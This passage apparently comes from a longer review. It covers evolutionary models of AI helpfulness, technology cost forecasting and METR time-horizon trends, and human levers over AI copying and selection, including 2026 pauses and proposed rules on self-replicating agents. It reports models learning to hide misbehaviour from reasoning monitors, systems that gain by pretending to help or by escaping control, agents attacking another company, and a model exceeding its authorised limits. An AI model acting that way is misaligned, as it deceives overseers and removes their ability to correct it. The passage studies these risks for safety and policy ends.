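AI systems that help people may have fewer resources left for spreading. In the companion paper *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour such systems anyway. It does so only if people direct their support to the systems that help them. If a helpful system makes people richer and they buy more AI of every kind, its rivals gain just as much without using any of their own resources to help.

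They imagine failures, such as a fault in shared weights, that hit a whole AI lineage at once. People then restore some of the damaged systems. Let $p$ be the probability of such a failure in each generation, $c$ the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and $s$ the probability that people correctly restore a helpful system or refuse to restore an unhelpful one. Let $h$ be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

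$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{(1-p)h}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. The formula applies when $s$ is above one half. Helping works as insurance. It slows growth in normal generations but brings in support after a failure.

Suppose that failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours helpful behaviour 20% of the time. That figure falls to about 8% if people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if they judge correctly less than about 86% of the time. It also falls to zero, however good people's judgement is, if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

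Rewards in normal times can work much better than rescue after a failure. If people judge correctly nine times out of ten whether a system is helping, selection favours helping all the time as long as the reward is at least 12.5% of what a system normally earns. Such rewards also seem closer to the present situation, in which customers pay for AI systems every day and seldom have to rescue them. But the rewards depend on people judging accurately which systems are really helping.

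That judgement may not last. Checking AI systems takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it, people who leave it to others do better. In the model, careful people become rarer because they have fewer descendants. That would take many human generations, but real people could stop checking within months. Penalties also have limits. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties for unhelpful behaviour can make appearing helpful or evading control more rewarding for a system than helping.

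Even if selection keeps a population of AI systems partly helpful, those systems may do people more harm than good. In one set of 1,000 simulations, with the same starting point but different random failures, the human population reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Early random failures can therefore decide the outcome in Lo and Zhao's model. The 52% figure does not forecast human survival, because Lo and Zhao assumed how much AI activity helps or harms people.

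Brennan and colleagues apply the reasoning about growth regret to agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. If an automated test rewards only finished tasks, selection favours agents that always finish them. If people then use these agents and reward obedience in one generation out of five, the lineage will last five generations on average, dying out the first time people reward obedience.

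Agents that keep learning from people's rewards do better, because they come to choose each action as often as people reward it. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo this, though it takes longer if the agents have first learned more from people. The agents also learn people's mistakes. If careless reviewers rewarded a forbidden action in 5% of generations, the fastest-growing lineage would be one in which 5% of the copies took that action.

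## What evolutionary models can forecast

The models of self-designing AI systems depend on quantities that nobody has measured, so we cannot use them to predict what will happen in a particular year. Forecasters usually start from historical records instead. They may want to know how fast a technology will improve, in which direction it will change, or which design will appear. A forecaster in 1870 could reasonably have expected writing machines to get faster and cheaper, but could not have foreseen that offices would use the QWERTY layout for more than a century.

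### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law is

$$\text{cost} = a \times (\text{cumulative output})^{-b},$$

where $a$ is the cost of the first unit and $b$ measures how quickly costs fall. If $b$ is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-0.32}$, or 0.80, a fall of about 20%. If the first plough costs 100 shillings, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the 1,024th only 11.

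Under a rival rule, cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much people produce. The rule generalises Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A rule that combined the two fitted the past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

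The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. If cost falls at a constant rate $m$ and cumulative output grows at a constant rate $g$, cost also follows Wright's law, with $b = m/g$. For example, if output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and both laws fit. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in output in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

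This matters to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by subsidising production. The subsidy would lower costs under Wright's law but not under Moore's, and it is hard to tell from the records which law holds. Even under Wright's law, forecasters have to decide whose output to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares a model in which countries learn from one another's wind and solar projects with models that forecast each country separately.

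### How forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly errors grow. Their forecasts assume that the average yearly change in (the logarithm of) cost over the last $m$ years will continue. Real costs also receive a random shock every year, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the average squared error should therefore grow in proportion to

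$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the accumulated shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend, and shrinks as the forecaster uses more years of data. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this value, so it is about nine times as large twenty years ahead as one year ahead.

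Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but were larger overall, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, as they should if trends are fairly stable. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

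They started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster could not have known at the start of each record which ones to leave out. The results are good evidence that technologies which are getting cheaper tend to keep getting cheaper, but they don't help identify which new technologies will get cheaper.

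Forecasts can also be too pessimistic about a whole group of technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, based on expert opinion, Moore's law and Wright's law. Every method underestimated how fast costs would fall.

### Do the curves need Darwin?

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that theoretical models can produce the mathematical form of Wright's law. The economist John Muth published one in 1986, based on random search. Suppose a smith tries a random change of method with every plough he makes, and keeps the cheapest method found so far. One try in 8 gives a method that costs half as much as the original or less, one in 64 gives a method that costs a quarter or less, and so on. After 8 ploughs his best method will typically cost about half as much as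 the original, and after 64 about a quarter. This is Wright's law with $b = 1/3$.

The smith's search is blind variation and selective retention in Campbell's sense, but it doesn't require a population of ploughs or smiths that reproduces. Larger workshops could also lower costs without any search, by spreading the price of a forge over more ploughs. Nagy and colleagues found that a rule based only on annual output, which represents such economies of scale, did worse than the others at short range, but not dramatically. Wright's law is therefore compatible with selection between competing designs but is no evidence for it. The usual interpretation of the law also assumes that knowledge accumulates without loss, whereas evolutionary models can include loss. Henrich's islanders, for example, could forget how to make good nets.

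### Rates of cultural change

Many writers expect technology to evolve faster than animals because people direct their changes and can learn from anyone, not only their parents. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested whether it does by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in animals. The artefact rates came from single measurements, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots. He measured change in darwins,

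$$r = \frac{|\ln(x_2/x_1)|}{\Delta t},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average sizes at two dates and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. If the average plough went from cutting 12 cm deep to 13 cm in a century, the rate would be about 800 darwins.

Comparing such rates is risky because they depend on the interval over which they are measured. If arrowheads grow longer for ten years and shrink back over the next ten, the rate of change is high in each decade but zero over the twenty years. Perreault found that both kinds of rate fall as the interval gets longer. Archaeologists usually have longer intervals for older periods, which helps explain why ancient technology seems to have changed so slowly.

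Artefacts still changed faster after he allowed for this. A typical measurement changed by 1.4% in animals and 2.2% in artefacts over one year, and by 6% and 42% over a thousand years. These figures count increases and decreases alike, so they do not show that artefacts improved faster, or why they changed.

Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, accepts the result for artefacts but denies that cultural inheritance is what makes change fast. She compares the evolution of the bow and arrow with that of the human arm. A maker can alter a bow relatively easily, but a mental skill such as imitation is closely connected to the rest of the person, and its workings are hard to see. Even if people inherit such skills culturally, she expects them to evolve more like arms than like bows. If she is right, forecasters should consider both how people pass a thing on and how easily makers can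 change one part of it without spoiling the rest.

*Game-Changing Innovations* describes a cultural model that produces sudden bursts of change or gradual change, depending on its parameter values. The paper also warns that gaps in the archaeological record can make gradual change look sudden.

### Direction and the problem of circularity

Selection theory predicts that a trait will become more common if designs are copied more because they have it and makers reproduce it. To turn this into a forecast, we need to know in advance what buyers or evaluators will reward and whether they will go on rewarding it. We also need to know whether makers are changing the trait in the opposite direction, as Nettle's forgetful singers did when they simplified the complicated songs they preferred.

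Saying that the fittest technologies spread predicts nothing if we work out what is rewarded only by looking at what succeeded. Suppose heavy ploughs sell best one year, and a historian explains that they were the fittest. If light ploughs sell best the next year, the historian can say the same about them. The explanation would fit any sales figures, because "the fittest ploughs" just means the ploughs that spread.

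Biologists have faced the same objection. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring its traits make it likely to have, rather than the number it actually has. Burian's twins are equally fit on this view, even though lightning kills one before he has children.

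The same reply works for ploughs if someone measures the relevant trait before the ploughs are sold. An engineer could test in spring how hard a horse has to pull each plough, and forecast that the ploughs that are easiest to pull will gain customers over the next year. If they don't, the forecast was wrong. She might then suspect that farmers cared more about price, but she would need another year's sales to test this. Rogers and Ehrlich's study of Polynesian canoes met only part of this standard, because a difference in either direction would have counted as a success.

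In AI, developers often know what they are rewarding. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so we expect the largest gains there. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tasks with more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

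These results fit the forecast, but they don't show that selection caused the difference, because training mostly adjusts one set of weights rather than choosing among many models. The forecast would no longer hold if developers found good ways to reward judgement.

### Which designs will appear?

Inventors often make the same invention independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the United States Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Such cases suggest that an invention depends more on the available parts and knowledge than on any one inventor, as we would expect if new technologies combine existing ones.

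Several people often make the same invention independently, but this does not make inventions inevitable. Suppose successful attempts at possible inventions occur independently, with an average of one per invention. The Poisson distribution, which describes the number of such chance events, implies that 37% of possible inventions would have no inventor, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Of the inventions that people actually made, 42% would have several inventors, but no historian could list the ones that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in 1979 that such a chance model accounts well for the pattern of multiple inventions.

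What can be forecast also depends on the level of detail. Several people built typewriters in the nineteenth century, but they did not all arrange the keys the same way, and lock-in then made one arrangement standard. In the earlier example of competing ploughs, someone who knew every farmer's preferences could forecast that the district would settle on a single plough, but could only give odds of 40% to 60% on which one.

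*Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* describes a similar split among scholars of culture. Some look for regular patterns, while others think that accidents and human choices shape history. The paper finds that cultural traits evolve at similar relative rates in different parts of the world, which supports the search for patterns. But rates can be regular even if many of the details are accidental. A forecaster can be fairly confident about a function that many people want and that existing parts can serve, but much less confident about the product's exact form.

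### Extrapolating AI progress

The best-known AI trend is in METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone.

METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecast from that point depends heavily on which period is used to estimate the doubling time.

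| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

After two years, one forecast reaches less than two working weeks and another reaches most of a working year. A forecast based on a longer record is normally safer. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the expected squared error of a forecast five years ahead is proportional to 17.5 with two years of data and 8.6 with seven. But the formula assumes that the trend has not changed. If progress sped up in 2024, including the older data makes the forecast too slow.

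The choice of tasks also matters. METR had just revised its set, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. The tests also became too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The central figure fits the fastest trend, but the bottom of the range would mean no progress since Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It also explains that METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where progress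 will level off.

People have drawn different conclusions from the same numbers. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed of recent progress partly to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, and predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* calculates that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and says its author's forecasts for software, made a month earlier, were much too conservative.

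A related forecast proved too low within months. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the test tasks.

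In November 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that scores on the company's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists important reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

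This trend also depends on which models are counted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from the public models alone that ability jumped once without lasting acceleration, but not if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If AI systems are speeding up the design of their successors, the rate of progress will depend on how good each generation is at designing the next. Harris's lineage exponent describes this for a whole line of descendants, but nobody has estimated it for real AI systems.

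In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do at work. Figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that their models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustments, and part of the gap may be because people who know a project finish its tasks much faster than the outsiders whom METR times.

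A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take fifteen months at 89 days each or nearly three years at 196 days each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But a trend drawn from only four months has the same weakness as the fast trends he criticises.

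## Who controls copying and selection

People can influence evolution without being able to predict it. A dog breeder, for example, chooses which dogs mate but doesn't know what their puppies will look like. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the outcome of AI evolution depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

People can control how a system evolves by deciding who may copy it, what its copies inherit, how new variants arise, and what to reward. No single group makes all four decisions.

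| Lever | Who holds it now | Cost of using it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy a system | Companies for closed models, anyone with the weights for open ones | Fewer people can study and adapt models | Theft, leaks and unauthorised copying |
| What copies inherit | Developers | Keeping records and discarding useful models that carry a flaw | Traits pass unnoticed through a model's outputs |
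| How variants arise | Developers, with growing help from language models | Slower research | Systems propose changes that nobody expected |
| What people reward | Companies, the people who write tests, users and buyers | Careful evaluation takes time and money | Tests and judges reward the wrong thing |

Removing any one of the four conditions would stop evolution by selection. For instance, copies cannot evolve if they are identical or if their differences don't affect further copying. But companies want better models, so they are unlikely to give up variation or stop favouring the models that do well. Copying is the easiest of the four to restrict without giving up improvement.

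### Permission to copy

*Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* puts the restriction on replication first. It calls for centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favours the systems best able to escape it.

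Imperfect control can still make every kind of program die out, so the argument does not require absolute control. But nobody knows in advance how fast an escaped system would multiply or how well it would hide, so a large safety margin makes sense.

It is harder to say who would exercise this control. A company can refuse to release a model's weights, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A central authority would also have great power over which AI everyone else could use. If it chose badly, there might be no rival lineage left with the right behaviour. In Lo and Zhao's model, the presence of such a lineage allows selection to correct a faulty test.

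*Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if many of them cooperated. But central control would work better for robots than for software, because someone has to build a robot's body and inspectors can watch a factory, while a program needs only a computer with enough memory.

Boudry endorses a narrower ban, on releasing self-replicating agents. This ban would have few drawbacks at present, because most customers want an agent that does a job, not one that copies itself without permission. Criminals would ignore the ban, as they ignore laws against computer viruses. It would also miss an agent that began to copy itself only after its release, unless developers tested for this beforehand.

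Limits on what agents can do for themselves would also help. In Lo and Zhao's model of people and AI, an AI population that relies entirely on people to restore it after failures cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population declines, it can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population and the AI's harmful influence shrinks. This protection holds even if the AI systems do too little to help people, but not if the systems can restore themselves and grow without human help. The result is a reason to stop agents from acquiring their own computers, whether or not they can copy themselves.

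### Thresholds of evolvability

Any ban needs a definition of self-replication. An office agent that starts ten helper agents on its owner's account is making copies of a sort, and few people would want to outlaw that. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself without help.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist.
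- It has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, users' attention or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to outside systems, such as websites, cloud computers or robots.

One example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own instructions, skills, memory and helper agents while it works. Someone who examined only the original model would miss these changes.

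Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that include instructions, memories, tools and merged models. They would also set conditions for release. For example, an agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Developers would also have to test whether the agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

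The records would be valuable even without the restrictions. They would show which AI variants had descendants and how many, as the smiths' order books would for ploughs. But they would not cover training data. If a model picked up a preference for owls from training on another model's lists of numbers, a record of its instructions, tools and mergers would not reveal the trait's source. Developers would also need to record which models wrote the training data.

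The proposed thresholds are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property should trigger controls or how the properties combine. The Darwin Gödel Machine copies, alters and selects agents, but inside an experiment that people run. A commercial agent with a browser and a lasting memory may be much less able to evolve but have far more access to the outside world. A regulator who only counted properties could easily misjudge which system was more dangerous.

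A more direct measure would be the average number of lasting copies each agent makes outside its owner's control. If that number stayed above one, the population would grow. But testers would struggle to estimate it before release, because an agent might escape only once in many thousands of tasks.

### Objective rewards and their limits

Once AI systems design their successors, people have less control over how variants arise, but in Harris's model people still allocate the computing power. He suggests limiting how much any program can gain and basing the allocation on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task like sorting lists. Programs judged this way do not need to impress people to gain computing power.

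A system can also meet objective criteria without doing what its developers intended, as Harris accepts and as GenProg's file-deleting program showed. Relying on such criteria limits what developers can reward, because a computer can check whether a list is in order but not whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

Rewards also affect traits that nobody is trying to select, such as bad hips in dogs bred for their coats. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) explains that Darwin called this unconscious selection, as opposed to the methodical selection of breeders who pursue a goal.

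Lo and Zhao show that penalties for selfishness can be too harsh as well as too mild. In their example, the penalty is the share of its copies that a system loses when evaluators judge it to be selfish. Really helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%. A selfish system can avoid penalties by pretending to help, which reduces its growth by 15%, or by escaping human control, which reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that are openly selfish or really helpful. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or penalties.

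| Penalty | Openly selfish | Really helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A milder penalty doesn't make up for the disadvantage of helping. A harsher one does so much damage to helpful systems that evaluators misjudge that pretending to help works better. If evaluators made mistakes only 1% of the time, no penalty would be too harsh.

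Training can produce a similar effect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

For systems that improve themselves, Lo and Zhao want people to scrutinise the evaluation criteria independently and to test each improvement against broader measures of safety before keeping it or using it widely. If systems produce changes faster than people can assess them, developers may have to limit the search for variants or suspend self-improvement. This would slow useful research too. Outside evaluators also need access that a company may refuse, and they can make mistakes. Several evaluators with different tests would be safer than one official test, because every developer would learn to pass the official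 one.

### The precautionary principle

All these measures have costs, and nobody knows the probability of the disaster they are meant to prevent. Müller and colleagues take their version of the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They go further than the declaration, arguing that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, it is unacceptable to plan for anything less than the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that confident statements about timing are unwise because AI development is secretive and its progress is self-reinforcing.

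Boudry argues that refusing other technologies besides nuclear power has also caused harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. He also doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies people to judge whether an AI system would have goals of its own, which he sees as partly a question for psychologists and biologists.

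Boudry's examples count against a rule that considers only the dangers of acting. The Rio wording is more modest, because it asks for cost-effective measures, which means considering costs. It rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but still lets people compare harms. Boudry's objection applies more strongly to Müller and colleagues' focus on the worst outcome, since a ban on useful AI research could also have a terrible worst outcome, such as failing to find a treatment in the next pandemic.

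Boudry allows an exception for irreversible catastrophes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this exception an "anti-catastrophe principle". It fairly easily justifies a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because the benefits given up are small. Suspending all self-improvement is harder to justify, since it would give up much more.

### Why one developer may not be enough

A developer can breed its own models carefully and still have little influence on AI as a whole. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of the AI that people use. Use of each developer's AI grows by 10% a month while the developer keeps working and stays level while the developer pauses. If one developer pauses for three months and the others carry on, its share falls from 20% to 15.8%. If it does this every year, its share after five years is under 6%, though its models may still be as safe as ever.

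If all five developers pause together, each keeps its 20%. A developer therefore loses much less by taking a precaution if its rivals take it too. This is the main argument for coordination or a law. However, competitors who agree to slow down may breach competition law, and a law that suits the biggest companies may keep smaller ones out.

The example assumes that customers don't care about caution. If they do, as airline passengers did after Lockerbie, a pause may win business. The example also leaves out the possibility that the others copy a pause that turns out well. Lo and Zhao's models do not settle the matter, because they leave out selection through the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

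Caution among companies can decline in two ways. Careless companies may outcompete careful ones, which is selection among companies. The same companies may also become less careful because they fear being outcompeted, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. This second kind of decline can happen quickly, before any company has failed.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's commitments without eliminating the company.

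Events later in the year suggest the opposite. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

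Among OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI therefore accepted delays that could have lost it customers, which contradicts the claim that competition eliminates all caution.

It does not contradict the weaker claim that competition reduces caution. The August pauses were short, and OpenAI's came only after its agents had attacked another company. Fear of lawsuits or government investigations may have motivated the pauses as much as concern for safety did. To find out whether selection works against caution, researchers would have to follow the companies for longer and see whether those that paused lost customers, staff or investment to those that did not.

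The September calls for coordination fit the example of the five developers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns.

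On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord had no legal force, so a company could still gain an advantage by ignoring it. METR's investigation inside Anthropic showed that a company would let outsiders examine sensitive work, but Anthropic cut material from the published report and so still controlled what everyone else could check.

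### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover early and correct cheaply.

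Lock-in explains why a technology such as the QWERTY keyboard becomes hard to replace. Evolution can make an established technology even harder to remove. Typists may resist a new keyboard, but the old one doesn't get better at avoiding replacement. A population of self-copying programs could get better at avoiding removal if attempts to delete it missed the programs that were hardest to find and those programs then multiplied.

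Evolution can also make early evidence misleading. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after people had stopped penalising selfish systems. With 50 AI generations to each human generation, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87% or more throughout the first human generation in all three cases. In the long run, selection would have reduced it to 48%, 38% and 20%, the lowest of which was too little to sustain the human population in the model. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to these values, or about 12 to 42 years if a generation lasted a week. People who dropped the penalties and saw no harm for several years could easily conclude that the penalties had been unnecessary.

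However, evolutionary theory supplies some of the knowledge that Collingridge thought people would lack. If the copies of an escaped AI system varied and passed on their differences, traits that helped them multiply would tend to spread, although nobody can say what the system would look like after a thousand generations. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin used such reasoning in 1991 to argue that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control and that people should act early to shape it.

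The levers also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. A company can change a faulty test within days, and can return to an older model if it has kept the weights. But it cannot take back weights that others have copied, and a population of self-copying agents might be as hard to remove as the feral animals and plants described in *Getting Back to Nature*. By Collingridge's reasoning, developers can adjust rewards as they learn, but restrictions on self-copying have to come before the first release. These restrictions are also easiest to impose now, while hardly any business depends on agents that copy themselves.
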